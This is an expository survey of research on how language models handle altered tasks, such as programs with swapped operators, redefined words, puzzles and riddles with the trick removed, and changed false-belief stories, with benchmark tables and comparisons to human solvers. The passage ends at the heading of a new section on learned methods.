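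All four models in the study date from 2022 or 2023, and none is a reasoning model. There is little published evidence on how reasoning models would do on the same 11 tasks. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused the number-base problems with GPT-5 and other newer models, but it measured other things, such as how well a model identifies the condition that changes and the quantities that depend on it. GPT-5 scored 88.2 out of 100 at identifying the condition, which can't be compared with 38.6% of sums correct. Two-digit addition in base nine is probably easy for a current reasoning model, but this is an inference from how much a few examples improved GPT-4's accuracy. Tests with swapped symbols provide better evidence about later models.

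### Running programs under swapped operators

A programming language suits this kind of experiment because its rules can be written down completely. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models on a collection of tests called PLSemanticsBench. They gave the models a program in a small C-like language, along with a full set of rules for the language. The main task was to give the final value of every variable.

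The programs came in three versions. The first used the ordinary meanings of operators and keywords. The second swapped the meanings of twelve operators in pairs, including "+" with "-", "*" with "/", "<" with ">", and "==" (equal) with "!=" (not equal). The third replaced every operator and keyword, including "if" and "while", with characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script. Each prompt stated the rules that applied. Here is a simple example.

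```
x = 8 + 2;
if (x < 5) y = x * 3;
```

With ordinary meanings, x becomes 10. Since 10 is not less than 5, the second line leaves y at its starting value of 0. Under the swap, "+" subtracts, so x becomes 6. The sign "<" now means "greater than", so the condition holds, and "*" divides, so y becomes 2. A solver who forgets the swap only on the first line gets both values wrong.

The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. One, called K, has 36 rules that each carry out a fairly large step. The other breaks the same steps into 78 smaller rules. The table shows the percentage of 162 short, human-written programs for which a model got every variable right under the K rules.

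| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped operators | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |

The first five are reasoning models. DeepSeek made the fifth by training an existing Llama model on the output of its own reasoning model, R1.

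The scores in the column for ordinary meanings are weak evidence of whether a model reads the rules, since models need the rules only for the two altered versions. With ordinary meanings and no rules in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got every program right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93%, because they already knew how such a language works.

The size of a drop depends on the notation. With swapped operators, QwQ scored 7% under the smaller rules and 71% under the other notation, while o3-mini scored 63% and 41%. Repeated runs rarely differed by more than two points, so these differences aren't due to chance, and no single figure in the table measures a fixed property of a model. The broad order of the models is more stable. In both notations, the swap costs Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly any accuracy, while GPT-5-mini loses about a fifth of its accuracy and the distilled Llama model loses nearly all of it.

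### Why a swap hurts more than an unknown symbol

For every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped operators hurt performance more than rare symbols did. One might expect the opposite, because the rare symbols replace more of the program and models would rarely have seen anything like them.

The learned meanings of familiar symbols probably interfere with the new rules. A character from an ancient script has almost no learned meaning, so the model has little to rely on except the rules. With a plus sign, the model has to override a very strong learned meaning each time the sign appears, and nothing on the line indicates that this meaning no longer applies. Interference also fits the game experiment in the previous section, in which ordinary dictionary words lowered performance more than random strings did.

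The rare symbols also serve as a control. The distilled Llama model ran 58% of the programs correctly when every operator and keyword was unfamiliar, which would have been very hard without using the rules. So it had a method for running programs from written rules, but it stopped getting the right answers when familiar symbols were given new functions. This pattern fits interference from habit better than the other two explanations for a drop, which are recall without a method and greater difficulty.

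Thimmaiah and colleagues partly ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that the models could not read the formal notation. To check this, the researchers wrote five-option multiple-choice questions in which a model had to match a rule with its English description, or the reverse. Most models scored close to 100%, whether the symbols were ordinary, swapped or rare. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, reached only about 80% to 90% on some of the questions. The test shows that the models could recognise what the new "+" was supposed to do, although reading one rule at a time is much easier than applying dozens in the right order.

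The other possible explanation was tokenization. The rare characters break into several tokens each, which raised the median length of the short programs from 81 tokens to 142. Replacing them with single-token symbols didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy under the K rules went from 8.2% to 6.2%, or from 18.1% to 16.9% when it reasoned step by step. The check covers only this weak model, so tokenization might still matter for others. But tokenization can't explain the effect of the swap, since swapped programs have the same number of tokens as ordinary ones.

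Writing out the steps didn't solve the problem either. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned step by step, its score rose from 29% to 75% on ordinary programs and from 12% to 56% on programs with rare symbols, but with swapped operators it went from 4% to 3%. Step-by-step reasoning helps a model keep track of a calculation, but if the model uses the ordinary meaning of "+" at each step, it still gets the wrong answer.

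### Whether the wrong answers follow the ordinary meaning

If models fail out of habit, their wrong answers should be the ones that would be right under the ordinary meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers fit this pattern, but five models that reasoned step by step scored between 70% and 88% on ordinary programs and only 2% or 3% when the meanings were swapped. This is what one would expect if the models ran nearly every program in the usual way and were right only where the swap made no difference to the answer.

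Accumulated errors could also produce a score near zero. If a program uses swapped operators 20 times and a model applies the new meaning correctly 82% of the time, the chance of a perfect run is 0.82^20, or about 2%. A model that fails to apply the new rules about once in every five or six steps could therefore score nearly as low as one that never applies them.

Models of that generation could override a symbol's usual meaning in a single calculation. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes a prompt with two examples, 7 - 4 = 11 and 5 - 2 = 7, followed by 8 - 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, so they had inferred that the minus sign now meant addition. The older GPT-3.5 answered 5. This was only one prompt, but the result makes it more plausible that some of the failures on programs come from not applying a new meaning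 consistently over many steps.

Individual wrong answers provide more direct evidence. In Boolean algebra, where letters stand for statements that are true or false, AB ordinarily means "A and B", A+B means "A or B", and A' means "not A". *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports on a prompt that redefines AB as A+B and then asks for the simplest form of AB + A'B. Under the new definition, this is (A or B) or (not A or B), which is always true, so the answer is 1. A GPT model and a Gemini model both answered B, which is correct under the ordinary meaning. Their derivations were consistent from line to line but used the wrong definition. A third model used the new one. The example comes from a set of selected cases, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

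Results from two tasks by Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes rely on what is usual or true in the real world when a task departs from it. In the drawing task, GPT-4 had to write code to draw an object upside down or on its side, with a line at what should be the top of the picture. In several cases it moved the line correctly but left a house or a penguin upright. For objects with a natural right way up, its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 44.0% when it had to turn them upside down. For other objects the drop was smaller, from 76.2% to 58.0%, partly because judges couldn't mark those as the wrong way up. In the logic task, models were more often right when the correct answer agreed with what they treated as true in the real world, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion without using the premises.

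### Longer programs

On longer programs, the swap lowered even Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a second set of programs, which a language model had translated from C++, with a median length of 106 lines. A random code generator produced a third set, with a median length of 794 lines and deeply nested loops and conditions. These are the scores under the K rules.

| Model and program set | Ordinary meanings | Swapped operators | Rare symbols |
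|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5-mini, translated | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| QwQ 32B, translated | 83 | 31 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, random | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini, random | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B, random | 16 | 0 | 3 |

The swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points on short programs and by 43 on the random ones. Some of this difference again comes from errors accumulating over more steps. A typical random program carries out 86 assignments (steps that give a variable a value). If errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the result, the score of 69% without the swap would require 99.6% accuracy per assignment, and the score of 26% with it would require 98.4%. Roughly one more error per hundred assignments would therefore explain the whole drop. But at 98.4% accuracy, Gemini would score about 87% under the swap on the short programs, which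 typically have nine assignments, and it scored 97%. It must therefore have made more errors per step on the random code, perhaps because the nesting and length made it harder to keep track of the redefinition.

Because an answer counts only if every variable is right, the scores also understate how much the models got right. On the random programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of individual variables right with ordinary meanings, 85% with rare symbols and 53% with the swap. By this measure, the swap lowered accuracy by 41 points and the rare symbols by 9, so the swap's larger effect is clearer than in the stricter scores.

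Two further tasks asked models to write out the steps. In one, models had to list the rules that apply to a single statement, in order, without keeping track of changing variables. Under the K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% with ordinary meanings, 98% with the swap and 90% with rare symbols. The swap lowered o3-mini's score from 93% to 65%, even though the task required no long calculation. In the other task, models had to write out the complete sequence of rules and variable values for a short program. Only four models succeeded on any program. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 25% of the programs under the K rules, whichever symbols the programs used. The difficulty clearly comes from the length of the task and has little to do with changed meanings.

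### A follow-up in which new symbols did more harm

A follow-up from the same group, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), partly reversed the order of the two changes. It required much less output from the models, which only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, one for every type of error: a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. This time all the new symbols were single tokens. The study tested open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families.

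The median drop on the human-written programs was 19 points for the swap and 32 for the new symbols. The design of the test explains much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier result. The swap does not change "break", "continue" or the remainder sign "%", and an undeclared variable is an error whatever the operators mean. Only one of the five errors, division by zero, involves an operator that changes. The new symbols also replace "break" and "continue", and the errors that models missed more often in that version were the ones involving these two keywords.

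In the swapped language, the multiplication sign means division, so a division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`, which is harmless under the ordinary meaning. Accuracy on this error fell under the swap. Division by zero makes up one sixth of the test, so a model that missed every case and did not change elsewhere would lose 16.7 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points. Most of their drop could therefore come from division by zero, the only part of the test where the swap could mislead them, which would be consistent with the interference account.

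The strongest model overall, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B, fit the earlier pattern of lower scores with swapped symbols than with new ones. Under the K rules, it scored 99% with ordinary meanings, 77% with the swap and 98% with new symbols. Weaker models often scored poorly with any unfamiliar notation. Without step-by-step reasoning, Ministral 3 14B scored 90% with ordinary meanings, 75% with the swap and 32% with new symbols. With reasoning, those scores were 99%, 79% and 91%. Reasoning nearly removed the harm from new symbols but did little about the harm from swapped ones, much as it had for Llama 3.3 in the first study.

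A conflicting symbol is therefore not always worse than an unknown one. An unknown symbol requires the model to look up a meaning, which more capable models mostly manage by working carefully. A conflicting symbol remains a problem until the model can also suppress its habit of using the familiar meaning. None of these results covers the strongest current systems, because the 11 models in the first study came out in 2024 and 2025 and the follow-up excluded commercial models.

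### Redefined words, from 2023 to 2026

Surprisingly, larger models did worse on some early tests with redefinitions. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which accuracy fell as models grew. One group of items redefined a familiar constant or word, for instance by setting π to 462 and then asking for its first digit. According to Wu and colleagues, the suggested explanation was that larger models rely more on information memorized from their training text, and so fail when the task contradicts it. In the same year, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on Python programs that swap the names of two built-in functions, such as those that print text and measure length. The models tended to keep using the names in the normal way, and larger models sometimes did worse on this test too.

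Recent models have largely reversed that pattern on the same kind of item. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (November 2026) reuses 1,244 of the 2023 redefinition items. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition in the prompt, both used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were responding to the instruction and not just favouring odd answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although released in 2026, followed the stated meaning on only 63.0%.

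These items are short, and each requires the model to apply a new meaning only once or twice. The nearly perfect scores show that a direct conflict with training is no longer enough by itself to make the best models fail. But the scores are weak evidence of how well those models would handle an 800-line program in which the same conflict comes up hundreds of times.

A model can also follow a definition in its prompt only partly. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the researchers told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The probability of "letter" as the next word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. About two fifths of the probability remained on other words.

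The contrast between conflicting and unknown symbols extends to words. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions wrong when common words had a new definition, 25.3% when the words were invented, and 14.8% when the words had their usual meaning. Invented words are the rarest of the three, so rarity alone can't explain the errors. However, the study is largely about definitions missing from the text a model receives, so the figures may not isolate failures to follow a definition that is present.

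Taking a vote among several answers worked poorly for redefined common words, leaving 65% of the original errors in place, compared with 43% for words with their usual meaning. These errors matter in documents such as contracts, which routinely give ordinary words a narrower meaning. On contract questions chosen as examples, GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly when it had the definition, but without it interpreted the word more broadly than the contract allowed.

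## Experiments with altered riddles, puzzles and easy questions

Experiments with changed rules state the new rule in the prompt, but researchers who alter a puzzle usually don't point out the change. They take a well-known problem, change one detail so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, and leave most of the wording alone. The change often makes the problem much easier. If a model solves the original but fails the easier version, the failure can't be due to the difficulty of the altered problem.

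### Puzzles with the difficulty taken out

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made easy versions of 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and called them "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

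The chameleons can't all end up matching. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons matched, two counts would be zero, and so would the difference between them. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and changes of three can't bring any of them to zero.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons on the island are maroon. Malek and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including reasoning models, and found that they did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the unpuzzles. The models often reused steps from the solution to the harder puzzle.

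The researchers then checked whether the models could do the easy reasoning. They rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting, so that the chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who change clubs when they meet. The solution stayed the same, and every model did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles. The new setting probably helped because it removed the resemblance to a puzzle whose answer the models had memorized, whereas new names in the planning experiments lowered scores because they removed useful associations.

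### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to riddles and also tested people. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which follows from counting the days. (The versions used in the test have a one-night stay that begins on Sunday.) In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, because there are four people.

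The researchers made 30 such pairs and asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times. They asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the answers, and a person who independently marked 240 of them agreed closely with its marks. In a separate experiment, 100 adults at Princeton University each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, without a time limit.

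The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of the real riddles that each model could recite almost word for word when given the opening.

| Solver | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Real riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
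| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Average of the models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

Across both kinds of question, the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, so the overall score alone would not have shown the difference. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, while people had taken the riddle too literally in 57.6% of their errors on real ones.

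Asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event suggests that there is a catch, so one could object that the models were responding sensibly to an odd question. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be a rational guess from experience, but they maintain that the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. A stronger reply is that people got 80.5% of the same questions right, even though they saw them mixed with real riddles.

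The marking was also fairly generous. An answer that relied on an unintended trick counted as correct if the trick worked, so a model could get credit for saying that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. The researchers had originally planned to accept only the intended answers. Under that stricter marking, the models' scores showed the same pattern, and people scored 36.7% on real riddles and 77.4% on altered ones. A few of the intended answers are debatable. For example, the only accepted answer to when Christmas ends is 25 December, although in some traditions it ends in January. But one question in 30 can change a score by only about three points.

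The comparison between people and models is less fair on real riddles than on altered ones. The researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but could not do the same for the models, which had probably seen most of the riddles. The models' 34-point lead is therefore weak evidence that they are better than people at working out riddles.

### How recall helps and hurts

To measure how well the models knew the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and told them to continue the text exactly. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the true ending, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as almost word for word. All nine models could recite the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that none of them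 could recite.

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the real ones. Across individual riddles, recall that was one standard deviation better went with 1.43 times the odds of solving the real riddle but 0.76 times the odds of solving its altered version. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) A model with a 50% chance on both would then have about a 59% chance on the real riddle and 43% on the altered one.

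This is good evidence that memory caused some of the errors, because a general weakness at riddles would lower both scores. But memory can't fully explain the errors, since a model can evidently memorize a riddle and still account for a change in the question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles, yet Claude answered 34.6% of the altered ones correctly and Gemini 86.0%. The researchers estimate that Claude looked for a trick in 78% of its answers to altered riddles and Gemini in only 3%.

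The study's main limitation is that no model ran in reasoning mode. The researchers tried it for Qwen3.5, but the requests kept timing out. The instruction to explain the answer in one sentence also left the models little room to check a remembered answer against the question. The scores therefore measure quick answers, and a model that reasons first might do much better.

### When reasoning leads back to the old puzzle

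Earlier evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't always help. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles, and found cases in which models recognized a stated condition and then explained it away. One prompt specified that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs). The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another problem, a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", so their number could never grow. The model read this as temporarily infertile, which turned the question back into the well-known Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits.

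Jang and colleagues wrote 80 altered puzzles, each with a very simple answer. In one, the solver must measure three gallons of water with several jugs, one of which holds exactly three gallons. The table compares models with and without reasoning. In two rows, the reasoning version is a separate model that developers trained from the version without reasoning.

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
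|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Reasoning lowered three of the scores by 20 points or more, had little effect on two and raised one. Misreading doesn't explain the large drops for the two Qwen3 models. A language model checked whether the beginning of each answer reflected the stated conditions. For Qwen3-32B, 96% of answers with reasoning passed this check, compared with 84% of those without, even though far fewer of the answers with reasoning were correct.

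The researchers also scored how close in meaning each paragraph of a model's reasoning was to the solutions of the original and altered problems. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one grew as the reasoning went on. The models seem to have started solving the altered problem, then drifted towards the familiar original.

The puzzle results need some caution because the 80 questions are variations on only ten puzzles. The results on altered mathematics problems are even less reliable. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 72.8% on original problems from the AIME, an American school competition, to 29.6% on altered ones. A language model wrote the altered problems, another filtered them and a person reviewed them, but at least three of the six examples printed in the paper are faulty. In one, the answer to (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 includes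 x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another is to find the least value of a sum that has no least value, because one number in it can be anything greater than 1. A third gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84.

Faulty reference answers could account for a large part of that 43-point drop. They also make another result harder to interpret. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose to 51.5%, while its score on the originals fell to 28.7%. Perhaps the shorter limit stopped the model from returning to the familiar solution. But a model with more time could also lose marks by correctly noticing, for example, that −1 is not a valid solution. The puzzles are better evidence because their intended answers are simple.

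Whether such a response is a mistake can also depend on what the user wants, since people make typing errors and a helpful assistant sometimes has to guess what they meant. Jang and colleagues tested three versions of a note telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions. The notes raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, still far below its score on the originals.

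### Altered stories about what people believe

The evidence on reasoning is more favourable in tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes, knows or wants. In a classic test, a person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The test-taker must say where the first person will look on returning. The right answer is the original place, because that person still believes the object is there.

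In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 could pass false-belief tests but failed after changes that seem trivial to people. One change made a container transparent, so the character could see what was inside and no longer had a false belief. Ullman concluded that GPT-3 had not really understood the principle behind the tests.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's kinds of alteration, because the old stories might have been in newer models' training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude, which they ran both with and without reasoning. Each answer got full, half or no marks. With reasoning, Claude scored 10 out of 14. Without it, Claude scored 7, even though it got half marks for correcting itself after a follow-up question.

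In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it pointed out that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself, and changed its answer to toys. Claude had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it until it was prompted again, and reasoning may often have the same effect as the extra prompt.

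With reasoning, Claude lost four points, all on stories in which the object was in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu will see the flower on coming home, but Claude described the story as a classic test of false belief and answered that Adu would look on the chest. No model scored any points on the two stories of this kind. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models could not picture the scene. A simpler explanation, that Claude recognised the standard test and gave the standard answer, fits its reasoning at least as well.

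De Haan and colleagues cite other results that support this second explanation. In one set of questions, the character has a false belief in some cases, as in the classic question, and a true belief in others. From its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini improved from 62.5% to 99.5% on the false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on the true-belief ones. The larger o1 instead improved on true-belief questions with more reasoning, from 37% to 49%.

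These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model that reasons in writing can check each detail against the question, which helped Claude with Jake's shoe box, but it can also reconstruct a familiar problem, as happened with the infertile rabbits. Which of these happens may depend on how closely a question resembles a famous one and on how the model was trained, but no study here separates the two factors. The studies also used small sets of questions, and few of the models they tested are among the strongest of late 2026.

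### Scores of the newest models on easy questions

Newer models do much better on questions designed to trip them up. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. The human score, based on nine people, is 83.7%. The SimpleBench website lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, and an earlier statement there that people beat every model tested is now crossed out.

The most detailed recent test comes from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that rename things, reorder the text or change the layout of a picture. The variants require the same skill and should be equally difficult, though their answers can differ. More than half of the families use images. Typical tasks are counting the mugs in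 a picture that have no steam, or naming the colour of certain letters in a neon sign.

The main score, *family pass^4*, combines two kinds of consistency. A model has to get the same question right repeatedly, and it has to do so for all four questions in the family. The researchers ran each question six times. If c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are the numbers of correct answers to the four questions, the score for a family is

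family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4)/15] × [C(c₂, 4)/15] × [C(c₃, 4)/15] × [C(c₄, 4)/15],

where each factor is the usual estimate of pass^4 for one question and 15 is C(6, 4). The result estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question, are all right. It is a severe standard. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six, its score for the family is only 5/15, or one third. If it gets any question right fewer than four times, its score is zero.

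The table shows the five best models and Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth. The last two columns show what the family score would be under two kinds of independence between errors. In the first, every attempt has the same chance of success, equal to the model's accuracy on single attempts. In the second, a model can keep failing the same question, but failing one question makes it no more likely to fail another in the family.

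| Model | Single attempts | Four attempts at one question, all right | Family pass^4 | If all attempts were independent | If only questions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
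| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% | 70% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the family score. This is well below their 96% to 98% on single attempts but far above the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent, because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its accuracy hardly changes between one attempt and four because it nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time, so asking again would rarely help.

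The actual family scores are only slightly higher than those in the last column. A model's failure on one question is therefore a weak predictor of failure on the others in its family. A model that lacked the skill a family tests should fail several of its four questions, but when leading models made errors in a family, they usually failed only one. Something about the particular wording or picture must have caused these errors. Models from different companies also often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong attempts.

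Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because nearly all of them got at least one of the 16 attempts in every family right. This measure is too lenient to support that claim, since a model gets full credit for a family even if it always fails three of the four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a given question right at least once in four attempts, so there were still a few questions it could hardly ever solve.

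Memorized puzzles are a minor part of the exam. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, a model gave the answer to a well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all attempts, but few of the questions were altered riddles, so the rate doesn't show how often the newest models would fail one. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the errors, using one failed answer per model and question. A second language model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

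With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on questions about symbols and numbers rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. Its score on questions about images rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2025 reasoning models on altered puzzles, although most of the questions have no famous original that a model could mistake them for.

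The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they screened the variants in a similar way with seven models. The error rates are therefore likely to be higher than on easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they did not select the questions directly against those models.

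People would not find it easy to reach a high family score either. The final set includes only seeds that at least three out of four people solved, and their overall accuracy on those seeds was 90.8%. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 attempts in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher if people's errors are also concentrated on particular questions, but this is unknown because each person answered a seed only once and nobody tried the variants.

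## How people respond to the same kinds of change

If models do worse on altered tasks, that sets them apart from people only if people cope well with the same changes. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such changes since at least the 1940s. Some changes barely affect people, while others increase the time they need to solve a puzzle from two minutes to half an hour.

### Puzzles in disguise

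Renaming has little effect on people, at least when the new names are ordinary words. In a classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. Greeno (1974) and Jeffries and colleagues (1977) replaced the characters with other pairs of creatures, such as elves and men, and found no measurable effect on how long people took or which moves they made. But elves and men still make sense in a story about a boat, so these results are weak evidence of how people would handle the random strings in the planning experiments.

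Disguising a problem more thoroughly has a much larger effect. In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the Tower of Hanoi as stories about monsters holding globes. The table compares the original with a version called Monster Change, whose rules Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) give in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*.

| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Three discs of different sizes | Three monsters of different sizes, each with a globe |
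| Places | Three pegs | Three globe sizes |
| One move | Move a disc to another peg | Change the size of a globe |
| Which piece may move | If discs share a peg, only the smallest | If globes have the same size, only the largest monster's |
| Forbidden move | Onto a peg that holds a smaller disc | To the size of a larger monster's globe |

The smallest disc corresponds to the largest monster. Suppose the small and medium discs are on the left peg and the large disc is on the right. The medium disc can't move, because the small one is on top of it. In the story, the large and medium monsters both hold small globes, and the small monster holds a large one. The medium monster can't change its globe, because the large monster is holding one of the same size.

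Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) reported that people took an average of 29.4 minutes on the hardest version, 16 times as long as the 1.8 minutes they took on the original. The ratio varies. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) compare groups whose average times for Monster Change ranged from 14 to 42 minutes when they had no model to manipulate.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difficulty to working memory, the limited amount of information people can hold in mind at once. With real discs, people can see which moves are legal by looking at the pegs. In Monster Change, they have to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with the other globes while remembering an awkward rule. In their computer simulation, working memory holds about five items, and a single Monster Change rule takes up four or five of those places at first. Human solvers spent most of their time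 on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished in about a minute, whichever version they had.

Lewis and Spoor instead suspect that people find the moves hard to picture because solid objects don't normally change size. In their experiment, students who could click on the globes to change them took about half as long as students using pencil and paper, although only six students used paper.

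On either account, people can plan two moves ahead in this puzzle, because they do so at the end of the session. For most of the session, though, the disguise prevents them from planning even that far. Poor performance on a disguised task is therefore weak evidence that a solver, human or not, lacks a general method.

Practice on one version of a puzzle helps people with other versions, even when they don't recognize what the versions have in common. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions of the Tower of Hanoi. People got faster from one version to the next, but only two people could accurately describe the similarities. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, named the original puzzle behind four of eight renamed planning domains. The two tests are very different, but models may be better than people at recognizing a familiar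 structure under new names.

### Sticking to a learned method

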